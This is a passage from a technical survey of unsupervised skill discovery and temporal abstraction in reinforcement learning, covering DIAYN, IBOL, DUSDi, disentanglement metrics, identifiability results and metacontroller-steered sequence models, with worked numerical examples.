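Suppose there are four skills and the logarithms have base 2. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 1, the reward is 2 bits. At 1/4, which is no better than guessing, the reward is 0, and at 1/8 it is −1 bit. The discriminator learns to recognise the skills from the visited states, while the agent learns to visit states that make the skills easier to recognise.

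This reward comes from a bound on the mutual information between states and skills, I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S). The second entropy depends on the true probability p(z|s) of each skill given the state:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) + E[log p(z|s)]

E stands for the average over skills and the states they visit. Calculating p(z|s) exactly would require adding up over every skill and state, so DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate instead. The error this introduces is a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

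E[log p(z|s)] = E[log q(z|s)] + E[D(p(·|s)‖q(·|s))]

A divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only make the total smaller:

I(S;Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)] = E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

The right-hand side is the agent's average reward. For example, if there are two skills and each state identifies the correct one with probability 0.9, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If a poorly trained discriminator assigns the correct skill a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the average reward is only 0.20 bits, and the 0.33-bit difference is the divergence. Training the discriminator closes this gap, while training the agent increases the mutual information.

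Eysenbach and colleagues also want each skill to act as randomly as possible. Their full objective is

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

The term I(A;Z|S) measures how much an action reveals about the skill once the state is known. It is high when the skills' policies are far apart, so DIAYN subtracts roughly what the Hellinger regulariser tries to increase. Eysenbach and colleagues subtract it because an outside observer can't see actions that leave the environment unchanged, such as how hard a robot grips a cup that doesn't move.

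DIAYN therefore gives the chessboard pair, the two options that go opposite ways on black and white cells, a much lower score. If every episode starts in the same black cell, both options spend half their time in that cell. Only the states visited in the other half identify the option, so the mutual information is 0.5 bits out of a maximum of 1. If episodes start in random cells, both options visit the whole board about equally, and the mutual information is almost 0.

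DIAYN picks each skill with equal probability during practice, which prevents one form of option collapse. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to pick each skill. In HalfCheetah, Eysenbach and colleagues found that it soon picked only a handful, because the skills that were already diverse received most of the training. DIAYN uses its skills equally often by design, so equal usage is not evidence that the skills have different roles.

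### Differences that mean nothing to a person

A discriminator can succeed using any difference that reliably separates the skills. Suppose one skill makes a robot stand with its knee bent at 0.50 radians and another at 0.52, and the angle varies by only 0.002 within each skill. The discriminator can identify the skill every time, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Two skills that made the robot run in opposite directions would also give 1 bit. Mutual information measures how reliably states identify the skill, but not how far apart those states are or whether a person would notice the difference.

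Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reward random actions to counter it. Random joint movements make the robot's knee angle vary more, so the skills have to differ more to stay recognisable. But a large difference between skills can still be hard to describe.

The paper's analysis of a simple grid shows what the objective rewards. Two skills share a square grid, and the agent can move in four directions. If random actions earn nothing, an optimal pair keeps one skill in the top half and the other in the bottom half, because every cell then identifies the skill. To stay in its half, each skill has to give up one of its four moves in the cells along the border. On a 10-by-10 grid, this lowers the average entropy of the actions from 2 bits to 1.9, so the full objective, which includes this entropy, is 2.9 bits out of a possible 3.

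A left/right split gets the same score. A person could name either pair of skills, but chance decides which pair the agent learns. Shorter borders score higher because fewer cells restrict the skills' actions, so the objective favours cutting a long rectangle across its width and placing borders at bottlenecks. In a grid such as four rooms, it should therefore favour skills that occupy whole rooms. This gives a better theoretical reason to expect readable skills than a distance between action probabilities does.

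In simulated robots, many of the learned skills were easy to name. HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged Ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but none of its skills walked in a straight line. The paper identifies these behaviours from videos and images, not by testing whether people could predict what a given code would do.

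Eysenbach and colleagues also trained a high-level policy to choose among the skills, keeping each one for 10 steps in a hurdle task with HalfCheetah and 100 steps in a navigation task with Ant. In both tasks, the agent outperformed several methods that didn't use skills. For the Ant task, they also tried a version that gave the discriminator only the robot's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they moved the body, and this did better still. But a person had chosen the centre of mass as the part of the state that mattered, so the skills' meaning no longer came from mutual information alone.

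### A code with several dimensions

DIAYN's code is a single index that identifies which skill is running, so it can't be used to change one aspect of behaviour separately. A code with several components is disentangled if each component controls its own aspect of the behaviour or the environment. For example, if one component controlled a car's speed, another its steering and a third its headlights, a driver could turn on the lights without changing course.

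Kim, Park and Kim (2021), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning*, propose a method, IBOL, that learns continuous codes and encourages their dimensions to be independent. It starts by training a low-level policy called the linearizer, which makes the robot easier to steer. The linearizer receives a goal vector g with one number between −1 and 1 for each state variable. At every step of a ten-step interval, it earns

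(1/10) · (s_{t+10} − s_t) · g

where t is the interval's first step. If g is (1, 0, −0.5) and the state changes by (2, 5, −1) over the interval, the reward at each step is 0.1 × (2 + 0 + 0.5), or 0.25. The second variable changed most but earned nothing, because its entry in g is 0.

IBOL then learns skills on top of the linearizer. A sampling policy produces varied trajectories by issuing goals. An encoder compresses the states of each trajectory into a code Z, and a skill policy learns to reproduce the goals from that code. All three train on an approximation of

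I(Z; G_t|S_t) − β · I(Z; S_{0:T})

where G_t is the goal at step t and S_{0:T} is the whole sequence of states. The code should contain the information needed to choose the goals but little else about the trajectory. In the main experiments, β was 0.01.

IBOL limits the information in the code by penalising deviation from a standard multivariate normal distribution. Part of this penalty is the total correlation, D(p(Z)‖Πᵢ p(Zᵢ)), which is 0 when the dimensions are statistically independent. Kim and colleagues argue that this makes each dimension represent a different part of the behaviour.

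### SEPIN@k and WSEPIN

To check this, they used two scores from Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*. Both scores build on the information about the state that component i provides when the other components, Z_{≠i}, are already known:

Uᵢ = I(S; Zᵢ | Z_{≠i})

Uᵢ is 0 if component i has no effect on the state, or if the other components already provide everything it does. SEPIN@k sorts the components by this quantity and averages the k highest values:

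SEPIN@k = (1/k) · Σ_{j=1}^{k} U_{r_j}

where r_j is the component with the j-th highest value. WSEPIN averages over all components but weights each one by how much it reveals about the state on its own:

WSEPIN = Σᵢ ρᵢ · Uᵢ, with ρᵢ = I(S; Zᵢ) / Σⱼ I(S; Zⱼ)

Do and Tran chose these formulas because a plain average penalises codes with idle components. Suppose two codes each have five components that independently provide 1 bit, but one also has five idle components and the other has fifteen. Their plain averages would be 0.5 and 0.25 bits, even though their useful components are equally good. SEPIN@5 and WSEPIN both give each code 1 bit.

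Do and Tran divide disentanglement into informativeness, separability and interpretability, and note that Uᵢ measures only the first two. They argue that measuring interpretability requires concepts that people have defined in advance, so that one can check whether each component matches a concept. Kim and colleagues left interpretability out for this reason. They point out that if points fill a circle evenly, any pair of perpendicular axes describes them equally well, so one cannot tell from the data which pair a person has in mind.

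Kim and colleagues compared IBOL with DIAYN and two related methods, VALOR and DADS, using the same linearizer and two-dimensional codes for every method. With eight trained policies per method, IBOL outperformed all three on WSEPIN, SEPIN@1 and the total information between the code and the final state for each of the four simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and a four-legged robot called D'Kitty). They report the scores as box plots without listing the values. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the number of intervals used to estimate the information from the 32 in the main comparison.

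These scores are weaker evidence of disentanglement than their names suggest. Kim and colleagues calculated them only from the robot's position at the end of each trajectory. That position has two coordinates for Ant and D'Kitty but only one for HalfCheetah and Hopper. A single coordinate can't show that two components control different aspects of the behaviour. With a two-dimensional code, SEPIN@1 counts only the better component, so the score can be high even if the other has no effect.

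The plots of Ant's paths are more helpful to a person. With IBOL, the direction of travel changed more smoothly and predictably with the code than with the other methods, so someone who had seen the plot could probably guess where a new code would send Ant. In later tests, high-level policies also learned to reach random goals better when they used IBOL's skills. Some of these benefits come from the linearizer, which made the other methods' skills more diverse too.

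### One component for each part of the state

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tie each component to a specific part of the state. Their method, DUSDi, starts with a state already divided into factors, such as the agent's position, its ammunition and the state of a target. The code has one component per factor, and the agent draws each component independently. DUSDi maximises

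Σᵢ [I(Sⁱ; Zⁱ) − λ · I(S^{¬i}; Zⁱ)]

where Sⁱ is factor i and S^{¬i} is all the other factors together. The first term rewards component i for influencing its own factor, and the second penalises it for influencing the rest. Hu and colleagues require λ to be below 1 because some influences are unavoidable. For example, a robot may have to move one object in order to use it as a tool on another. They set λ to 0.1 in all their experiments.

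Each component has two discriminators, one that sees only its own factor and one that sees all the others. The agent's reward is

r = Σᵢ [log qᵢ(zⁱ|sⁱ) − λ · log q′ᵢ(zⁱ|s^{¬i})]

The reward rises if the discriminator for "position" can identify the position component, but falls if another discriminator can also identify that component from the ammunition and the target.

The lower bound used in DIAYN also justifies the first part, but not the penalty. A weak second discriminator underestimates how much a component influences the other factors, so the agent can receive too small a penalty. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty needs an upper bound, but they use the lower bound because upper bounds are complex to calculate.

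With N factors, the reward has 2N terms, and a single value function would have to predict their noisy sum. DUSDi instead trains a value function for each component's pair of terms and adds up their predictions:

Q(s, a, z) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a, z)

Using separate value functions made little difference in the simplest environment but clearly helped in the two more complex ones. They help the agent work out which rewards its actions affected, but a single policy still produces all the behaviour, so they don't make the skill policy itself modular.

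### Two fair bits

To see what the different scores detect, suppose a code consists of two independent fair bits, Z₁ and Z₂, and the state has two coordinates. XOR (exclusive or) is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Values in the table are in bits, and λ is 0.1.

| State | Total information, I(S; Z) | WSEPIN | SEPIN@2 | DUSDi's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Z₁, Z₂) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (Z₁ XOR Z₂, Z₂) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
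| (Z₁, constant) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (Z₁, Z₁) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the first row, each bit sets its own coordinate, so the code is perfectly disentangled. In the second row, flipping Z₂ changes both coordinates, so changing only the second coordinate requires flipping both bits. But the state still determines the whole code, and each bit provides 1 bit of information that the other doesn't. WSEPIN and SEPIN@2 therefore stay at 1, and DIAYN's information term stays at 2. These scores measure whether the components are informative and separate, not whether each one controls a single coordinate.

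DUSDi's objective falls from 2 bits to 1 because the reward for Z₁ and the first coordinate drops to 0. Z₂ flips that coordinate half the time, so it no longer reveals Z₁. The penalty is also 0, even though Z₂ affects the first coordinate, because someone who doesn't know Z₁ learns nothing about Z₂ from that coordinate.

In the third row, Z₂ has no effect. WSEPIN stays at 1 because it gives unused components no weight, while SEPIN@2 falls to 0.5. WSEPIN alone would therefore not reveal that most of a code's components were unused. DUSDi's penalty applies only in the last row, where Z₁ influences the coordinate that belongs to Z₂.

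### What DUSDi learned

Hu and colleagues measured disentanglement with DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). Disentanglement is high if each component of the code affects only one factor, and completeness is high if only one component affects each factor. Informativeness measures how well the code predicts the states the agent will visit. They compared DUSDi to a version of DIAYN with the same multi-part code, using 100,000 steps of behaviour and three training runs per method.

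The experiments used three environments. In 2D Gunner, an agent moves around a plane, collects ammunition and shoots at targets. In Multi-Particle, one controller moves ten agents that each interact with their own station. In iGibson, a simulated robot moves around a room and operates appliances.

| Environment | Method | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Gunner | DUSDi | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
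| 2D Gunner | DIAYN, multi-part code | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.821 |
| Multi-Particle | DUSDi | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.849 |
| Multi-Particle | DIAYN, multi-part code | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.791 |
| iGibson | DUSDi | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| iGibson | DIAYN, multi-part code | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.752 |

The two methods' codes predict the states almost equally well, but DIAYN's components have almost no separate functions. Dividing a code into parts is therefore not enough to disentangle it. This evidence is stronger than that from most usage maps because the components were drawn independently at random. If a component consistently correlates with changes in one factor, it very likely causes them.

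However, the DCI scores use the same factors that DUSDi was trained to control, so they test whether training succeeded rather than whether the result is useful to people. A large literature also describes the weaknesses of such scores. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) reviews scores that compare a representation to known factors and reports that little is known about their implicit assumptions and what they truly measure. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) concludes that existing scores can fail to rate disentangled representations high and entangled ones low. These problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 0.864 and 0.016, but they make it harder to compare scores from different environments, such as 0.705 and 0.833.

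Hu and colleagues then froze the skills and trained a high-level policy to choose a new code every 50 steps. They tested each method with three runs on 13 tasks in four environments, the fourth of which was a simulated walker. DUSDi performed similarly to earlier methods on the walker, whose tasks mainly involve moving the body to a place or at a certain speed. It outperformed them on most of the other tasks, where the agent had to control several things at once. Because the skills stayed frozen, these results are direct evidence that the skills were reused. Many of the transfer tests for option-critic and its successors did not provide such evidence.

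The reason seems to be easier exploration. Three components with five values each give 125 combinations. An agent with unstructured codes might have to try all of them, but if the components work independently, five trials are enough to see the effect of every value. When one factor depends on another, the agent has to test combinations of the components involved, and the advantage shrinks.

But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of disentanglement. On these tasks, Hu and colleagues compared DUSDi to ordinary DIAYN, which has a single index, and not to the multi-part version. Part of the gain could therefore come from splitting the code into components, even if they weren't disentangled. In Multi-Particle, DUSDi also had about 9.8 million skill combinations, while DIAYN had 4,096 skills because it would struggle to learn millions of separate ones.

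Each component takes its name from a factor that someone has already labelled, but a name such as "position" doesn't explain what the component's values do. Value 3 might send the agent to the top left in one training run and to the bottom right in another, because within each factor DUSDi uses the same kind of reward as DIAYN. A person would have to observe each value to learn what it does, although learning five values for each of three components is much easier than learning 125 unrelated skills.

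### Why the factors have to come from somewhere

DIAYN's information term can't favour a disentangled code, because mutual information does not depend on how the codes are labelled. Suppose an agent in 2D Gunner has learned a perfectly disentangled set of skills for its 125 codes. If the codes were randomly reassigned to those skills, the agent could produce the same behaviour with the same mutual information. There are about 10²⁰⁹ ways to assign the codes, and only about 10 million of them keep each component tied to one factor. Some assignments may be easier for a network to learn than others, but the objective does not favour the disentangled ones. The multi-part DIAYN's scores are about what one would expect from this.

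*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result about learning factors from unlabeled data, such as images. Suppose independent variables z₁, …, z_d generate the data, with d at least 2. There are infinitely many invertible functions f for which every component of f(z) depends on every component of z, but f(z) has the same distribution as z. A model that generates the data from z and one that generates it from f(z) produce data with the same distribution, so no method that uses only the data can determine which variables are the true ones.

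In a simple case, two independent variables follow the same bell curve centered at zero. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow that curve. Someone who sees only the data can't tell which pair generated it. The XOR example is similar, because Z₁ XOR Z₂ and Z₂ are again two independent fair bits.

This is why IBOL's penalty can't select the right dimensions. Rotating its code leaves the dimensions independent and the penalty unchanged. Hu and colleagues make this objection to IBOL and cite the theorem. In Ant, the ambiguity is mostly harmless, since a code whose dimensions move the robot north-east and north-west is as easy to understand as one for north and east. The ambiguity matters much more when the factors are different in kind, such as a car's speed and its headlights.

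The theorem does not rule out learning disentangled factors in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that makes some solutions more natural than others. But a method depends on assumptions, called inductive biases, that fit both the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

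They also found no evidence that disentanglement helped with later tasks, for instance by reducing the data needed. DUSDi's results suggest that it does help, but Hu and colleagues chose most of their environments because the tasks required controlling several factors at once. They expected no large gain on the walker and found none. Disentangled skills probably help when the task divides into the same factors as the skills.

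DUSDi avoids the impossibility result because it receives its factors as input, a requirement that Hu and colleagues list as a limitation. They also tested a version in Multi-Particle that receives only images, after training a separate network to extract the factors. On two tasks, this version performed about as well as the one with direct access to the state, so a trained network can supply the factors. But the skills then depend on how that network has learned to separate them.

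### Supplying the factors or learning them

Some later methods meet the need for outside information by letting people shape the skills. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), the user defines the factors and can give some of them more weight. The method uses DIAYN for factors with a limited range, such as a robot's orientation, and METRA for unbounded factors, such as the robot's position on the ground. METRA rewards the agent for covering more of the state space. The agent learned its skills in simulation, and the researchers then ran them on a real four-legged robot. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) instead takes its skill space from recorded reference motions. In both cases, people supply part of the skills' meaning before training, so they don't have to work out all of it afterwards.

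Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, try to learn the factors from images by using the agent's own actions. They compare it to a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Pressing one switch and comparing the result to what happens when nobody touches the lamp shows which property that switch controls. Their method, ACF, estimates the ratio

P(s′|s, a) / P(s′|s, no action)

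If an action affects only one factor, the probabilities of the other factors are the same with and without the action. They cancel out, so the ratio depends only on the factor that the action changed.

This gives the method information that the impossibility theorem excludes, because the theorem assumes that the program only observes data. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each of ACF's learned variables is a smooth, reversible function of a different true factor. These conditions include that every factor has an action that changes it, and that each action's effect appears in at most one learned variable. Whether the second condition holds depends on the solution that training finds. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that their objective encourages solutions that meet it.

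ACF was tested on three small grid environments. In the hardest, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key and open a door. Each learned variable was used to predict each true factor, with a score of 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a useless one. Variables were then matched to factors to give the best overall fit. In DoorKey, the average score was 0.565 for the matched pairs and 0.250 for the strongest mismatches. Without the part of the objective that contrasts actions with doing nothing, the scores were 0.508 and 0.235. Given the variation across five runs, it's unclear how much this central part of the method contributed in DoorKey.

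ACF also failed to identify the door's vertical position. The agent needs to know where the door is to open it, but no action moves the door, so the method has no basis for giving its position a separate variable. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues did not train any skills on their factors, so it is still unknown whether learned factors of this quality would be good enough for a method like DUSDi.

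Even perfect factors might not lead to the skills a person expects. In the version of four rooms that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues used, the agent can turn as well as move, and its two coordinates and its orientation are enough to describe what it controls. Skills based on these factors would have one component for the column, one for the row and one for the direction the agent faces. A person could name each component, but none would be a skill for going to the eastern hallway.

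## Options found inside a single sequence model

An agent trained without options might still behave as if it had them. For example, a network that imitates people walking from shop to shop has to work out which shop they are heading for, and it may keep track of this internally even though its designer made no separate part for each destination. Kobayashi and colleagues looked for options of this kind in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), then trained an agent to choose among them. Option-critic learns a separate policy for each option, but here all the options share one network, and each option is a way of steering it.

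### A network that predicts actions

Kobayashi and colleagues started with a sequence model, the type of network behind language models. It reads the observations so far and predicts the next action and observation. They trained it on data from agents that visited coloured cells in a certain order. The layout changed in every episode, and stepping on the wrong colour ended the episode.

| | Grid world | Simulated robot |
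|---|---|---|
| Actions | Four directions | Forces at the eight joints of a four-legged Ant |
| Grid | 7 by 7, with 8 colours | 4 by 4, with 4 colours |
| Longest episode | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| Subgoals | Four fixed pairs of colours | Four single colours |
| Training tasks | 16, with three subgoals each | 16, with three subgoals each |
| Test task | Six subgoals in a row | Four subgoals in a row |

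In both environments, the training tasks leave out four of the possible transitions from one subgoal to another, and the test task consists entirely of those missing transitions. This makes the test tasks harder than their length suggests, because an agent that only repeats familiar sequences will fail.

The observations include the positions of the colours but not the task, so the sequence model has to infer the current subgoal from the agent's movements. To check whether it does, Kobayashi and colleagues examined its activations. At each time step, these are 256 numbers, and each layer adds its own result to them before passing them to the next. The researchers used a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the subgoal from the activations in the grid world. Its accuracy rose from 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent roughly halfway through the network.

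No probe could identify the subgoal correctly every time, because the first steps towards a red cell may also lead towards a green one. Even an accurate probe can only show that the activations contain information about the subgoal, which the network might not use to choose actions.

### A second network that steers the first

To test this, the researchers froze the sequence model and inserted a second network, the metacontroller, between two of its layers. The metacontroller has three main parts.

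At every step, an encoder produces a candidate code, z̃ₜ, made of eight numbers drawn from normal distributions whose means and spreads the encoder sets. During training, the encoder receives the activations from the whole episode, including later steps, so the code can reflect where the agent is going.

A switching unit then decides how much of the proposal to accept. It outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1, and the code in use becomes

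zₜ = βₜ · z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) · zₜ₋₁

Suppose one component of the current code is 1.0 and the encoder outputs −0.5 for it. With β = 0.01 the component becomes 0.985, almost unchanged. With β = 0.99 it becomes −0.485, close to the encoder's value. Unlike the encoder, the switching unit has no access to the future, so it can still work when the agent is acting.

Finally, a decoder turns the code into a matrix Uₜ, the internal controller, which changes the activations eₜ to

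eₜ + Uₜeₜ

The remaining layers process the changed activations as usual and predict an action. The controller stays the same as long as the code does not change.

The steered sequence model acts as an option's intra-option policy, and β acts as its termination function. The switching unit also receives the current code, so different controllers can stop in different places. Termination-DEOC's objective does not encourage this.

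### Why a controller lasts

The metacontroller learns from the same recorded behaviour, without any rewards or subgoal labels. At each step it minimises

−ln p(aₜ) + α · D(N(μₜ, Σₜ)‖N(0, I))

where p(aₜ) is the probability that the steered model gives to the recorded action. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's bell curves and standard ones with mean 0 and spread 1, and α sets its weight.

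Suppose the agent stands between a red cell on its left and a blue one on its right, and its past movements are consistent with heading for either. The sequence model's best prediction gives each direction a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. The encoder also receives the later part of the trajectory, in which the agent reaches red. If it outputs a code whose controller makes the model predict left, the first term falls to almost 0.

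The second term limits how much information the encoder can pass on. Without it, the encoder could use its access to future steps to send a new code for every action. For one component with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 3.8 nats. Sending such a code at each of ten steps adds 38 nats before weighting. Sending it once and keeping it for nine more steps adds only 3.8, because the switching unit ignores the later proposals and the encoder can leave them at the standard normal distribution, where the divergence is zero.

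Kobayashi and colleagues found it notable that the switching unit learned to switch rarely, and almost completely each time, although they had not penalised switching directly. But their penalty on information has a similar effect to the deliberation cost, because every useful switch incurs it.

This penalty could also cause collapse. The encoder sees the whole episode, so it could put the entire route into one code at the start and never switch again. That happened for most values of α when Kobayashi and colleagues trained the sequence model together with the metacontroller. When they froze the sequence model, a range of α values produced switches at the subgoals, probably because a frozen model can already steer toward one colour but cannot learn to follow a single code that specifies three.

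In the Ant version of this comparison, the jointly trained model started from the same pretrained weights but still lost the structure, so pretraining alone was not enough to preserve it.

### Do the switches match the subgoals?

In the three published example episodes from each environment, β jumps to nearly 1 when the agent changes subgoal and otherwise stays near 0. Kobayashi and colleagues call the division "essentially perfect". They knew the true subgoals and could compare the switches with them, which is a stricter check than the colour-coded paths in earlier studies.

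They don't report how often the switches matched over many episodes, though. In the analysis of different values of α, they labelled the matches by hand. That analysis used one randomly chosen sequence model, with ten metacontrollers for each value.

The match also depended on clean data. The sequence model still learned useful representations when some recorded actions were random, but the metacontroller became worse at compressing subgoals into codes as the demonstrations became noisier. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained the metacontroller on data cleaner than recordings of people or working robots would usually be. They removed the random actions in the grid world and used the Ant demonstrator's average action instead of a sampled one.

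### Switching on "go to blue"

A match in timing shows when a controller changes but not what it does. To find out, Kobayashi and colleagues let the Ant run with random codes and collected the codes that were active when it reached a particular colour and no other. In one test, they switched on one of these codes at step 30 in a new layout, where the Ant might already be walking towards something else. In another, they used the codes to make the Ant seek colour 1 straight after colour 0, a transition missing from the training data.

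| Test | Reached the colour without steering | Reached it with the code |
|---|---|---|
| New layout, code switched on at step 30 | 23% | 36% |
| Colour 1 straight after colour 0 | 10% | 24% |

This is better evidence of what a code does than a map of where an agent uses each option. The researchers changed the code themselves, so the difference in behaviour can't arise merely because the policy over options selected that code near blue cells. The gain was also about as large for the unfamiliar transition, which suggests that the code doesn't just replay a familiar sequence.

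But the effect is modest. Both gains are what one would expect if the code took full control in about one run in six and made no difference in the rest. Someone who predicted that the Ant would reach blue whenever "go to blue" was switched on would be wrong almost two times in three. Some of the collected codes may have had little to do with blue, because the Ant could have been going there anyway. Kobayashi and colleagues also mention that the codes came from noisy sampling.

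The comparison lacks a useful control, which is steering with a code collected for red. That would show whether the rise in visits to blue depends on the code used or whether any disturbance makes the Ant wander into more cells. The first explanation is more likely because the Ant turns back towards the chosen colour in the published examples, but there are only three of them.

Steering also tests only one aspect of modularity. Another is removal, which one could test by blocking the codes for blue and checking whether the agent still reaches the other three colours. Kobayashi and colleagues report no such test. Removal is less clear-cut here than in option-critic, because the codes form a continuous space and the network has no separate part for blue. Retraining the sequence model to improve one behaviour could also change all the others.

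### Learning to choose controllers

In the final stage, which Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, a new policy replaces the encoder. It sees only past and present activations, and everything else stays frozen. The process is as follows:

1. The policy picks a code, and the decoder turns it into a controller.
2. The steered sequence model chooses primitive actions, one after another.
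3. After each action, the switching unit calculates β. If β is below a fixed threshold, the same controller continues.
4. Once β reaches the threshold, the policy picks another code.
5. When the episode ends, the policy makes its choices more likely if the agent completed the task more often than average for that batch.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for visiting the whole sequence correctly and 0 otherwise. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, the pretrained model has only about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding when it samples actions directly. Choosing controllers instead can greatly improve these odds. In the grid world, if four controllers each carried out one pair of colours perfectly, picking six of them at random would produce the right sequence once in 4,096 attempts. Real controllers are less reliable, but the improved odds might still give the agent enough successes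 to learn from.

Fewer decisions also make it easier to work out which choice led to the reward. Kobayashi and colleagues compare reinforcing the code directly with training the same policy through the probabilities of all the actions that follow. Training through action probabilities adds noise at every time step, so the noise grows with the length of the episode. When the code is reinforced directly, the noise depends instead on the number of components in the code. Their calculation assumes that one code lasts the whole episode, so it supports the general idea but doesn't predict how large the gain should be.

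### Sparse rewards and new combinations

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both test tasks, while none of the baselines learned within a million episodes. The curves show the median of 30 runs, from ten sequence models with three metacontrollers each. For the Ant, the researchers divided the success rate by 0.7, the rate of the agent that had produced the demonstrations, so a plotted value of 1 means the Ant succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

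One baseline trained the sequence model's actions directly with a variant of GRPO, a common method for training language models on rewards. Another was CompILE, an earlier method that divides demonstrations into segments. A third used the metacontroller trained jointly with its sequence model. All three learned from the same kind of demonstrations, so subgoals in the data were not enough by themselves.

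The remaining baseline accepted a new code at every step. It had a high success rate at the start of training but did not improve. In Liu and Jing's four-rooms experiment, by contrast, options that always stopped after one step did about as well as lasting ones. Their agents could reach the goal by luck in a small grid and receive credit for each useful move. In the present task, a reward arrives only after a long and exact sequence, so having few choices to evaluate matters more. However, this baseline's metacontroller had also learned its codes without lasting controllers, so the codes themselves may have been worse.

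The result is good evidence of reuse, because the sequence model, decoder and switching unit stayed frozen while the agent combined their behaviours in orders absent from the training data. DUSDi's frozen skills offer similar evidence, but DUSDi received its factors as input, whereas this method inferred the subgoals from behaviour.

High success does not establish that each code kept one meaning, because the policy can use the current activations to pick different codes for the same colour in different situations. The task reward also had some influence on the metacontroller, because Kobayashi and colleagues chose the settings for every method by the best median result in reinforcement learning. For their own method, those settings included α, which affects where the switches fall. The comparison between methods is still fair in this respect, but someone without a test task would need another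 way to choose α.

An independent programmer began re-implementing the metacontroller in December 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. According to the PyPI page for *metacontroller-pytorch*, contributors have added a test in BabyAI, another grid world, and work on the coloured-cell environment is ongoing. This code could make a replication easier, but it isn't a replication.

### Tasks already made of subgoals

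The agents in the training data pursued one subgoal at a time, took nearly the shortest route to it and rarely turned back. Their tasks put the same four subgoals in different orders. The shortest accurate description of such behaviour is a list of subgoals, so a method that compresses behaviour well should find them. The training objective also assumes that each new code is independent of the last, which Kobayashi and colleagues say suits their hierarchical tasks.

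The match therefore shows that the metacontroller can recover a hierarchy when there is one. It gives little reason to expect readable controllers where behaviour has no clean divisions, as when a person carries a cup while looking for the door. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the set-up was controlled.

It probably also helped that the sequence model observes the colours but not the task. A code therefore has to supply the missing destination. The readable options in Young and Sutton's Compass task were similarly unable to observe the good edge. "Go to blue" also transfers to new layouts more easily than a mask over particular cells, because the sequence model can find blue in each one.

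It is less clear to what extent the options were already in the sequence model before the metacontroller was added. A controller changes thousands of connections at once, so it might add an ability instead of using an existing one. In an experiment that counts against this, Kobayashi and colleagues trained simpler controllers with the true subgoals as labels and inserted them into sequence models at different stages of pretraining. Controllers in models with more pretraining generally handled new combinations of subgoals better. If the controllers had supplied the whole ability, the amount of pretraining should have mattered much less.

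### From coloured cells to language

Kobayashi and colleagues hope to use metacontrollers to interpret and control large language models, but have not tested this. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that adding the same steering vector at every step does not suit reasoning, because the best direction changes between phases. This supports the idea of switching controllers, but doesn't show that a metacontroller would find the right phases.

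*Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) instead trains a language model jointly with a set of discrete codes that steer it. An observer can see directly which code is active, which makes the codes easier to analyse than ordinary activations. Kobayashi and colleagues lost the subgoals when they used joint training, but the two methods differ too much to treat this as a contradiction.

Steering may be a less dependable test in language models. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares models that write out their reasoning with models that reason in hidden activations before they answer. In three tasks about the stance a model takes, similar changes to the activations had much less effect on the output when the reasoning was hidden. The proposed explanation is that the change gets lost when the model moves from hidden reasoning to writing. A weak result could therefore mean that the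 researchers steered at the wrong stage rather than that the activations have no role. The Ant's controllers avoid this problem because they act on every action prediction.

A language model also has no list of true subgoals, so researchers could not check a controller's switches against known boundaries the way Kobayashi and colleagues did. They could still test whether the controller changes the text in a consistent way.

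## Skills defined by written rewards and chosen by readable rules

Kobayashi and colleagues had to run their controllers to find out what each code did. In NEXUS (Neural Execution Under Symbols), a method from Emunds and colleagues, people and a language model instead decide each skill's purpose before training and write it as a reward function. Readable rules can then choose among the skills. Emunds and colleagues present this as a remedy for option collapse, which the Hellinger regulariser did not prevent.

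### One network for each reward

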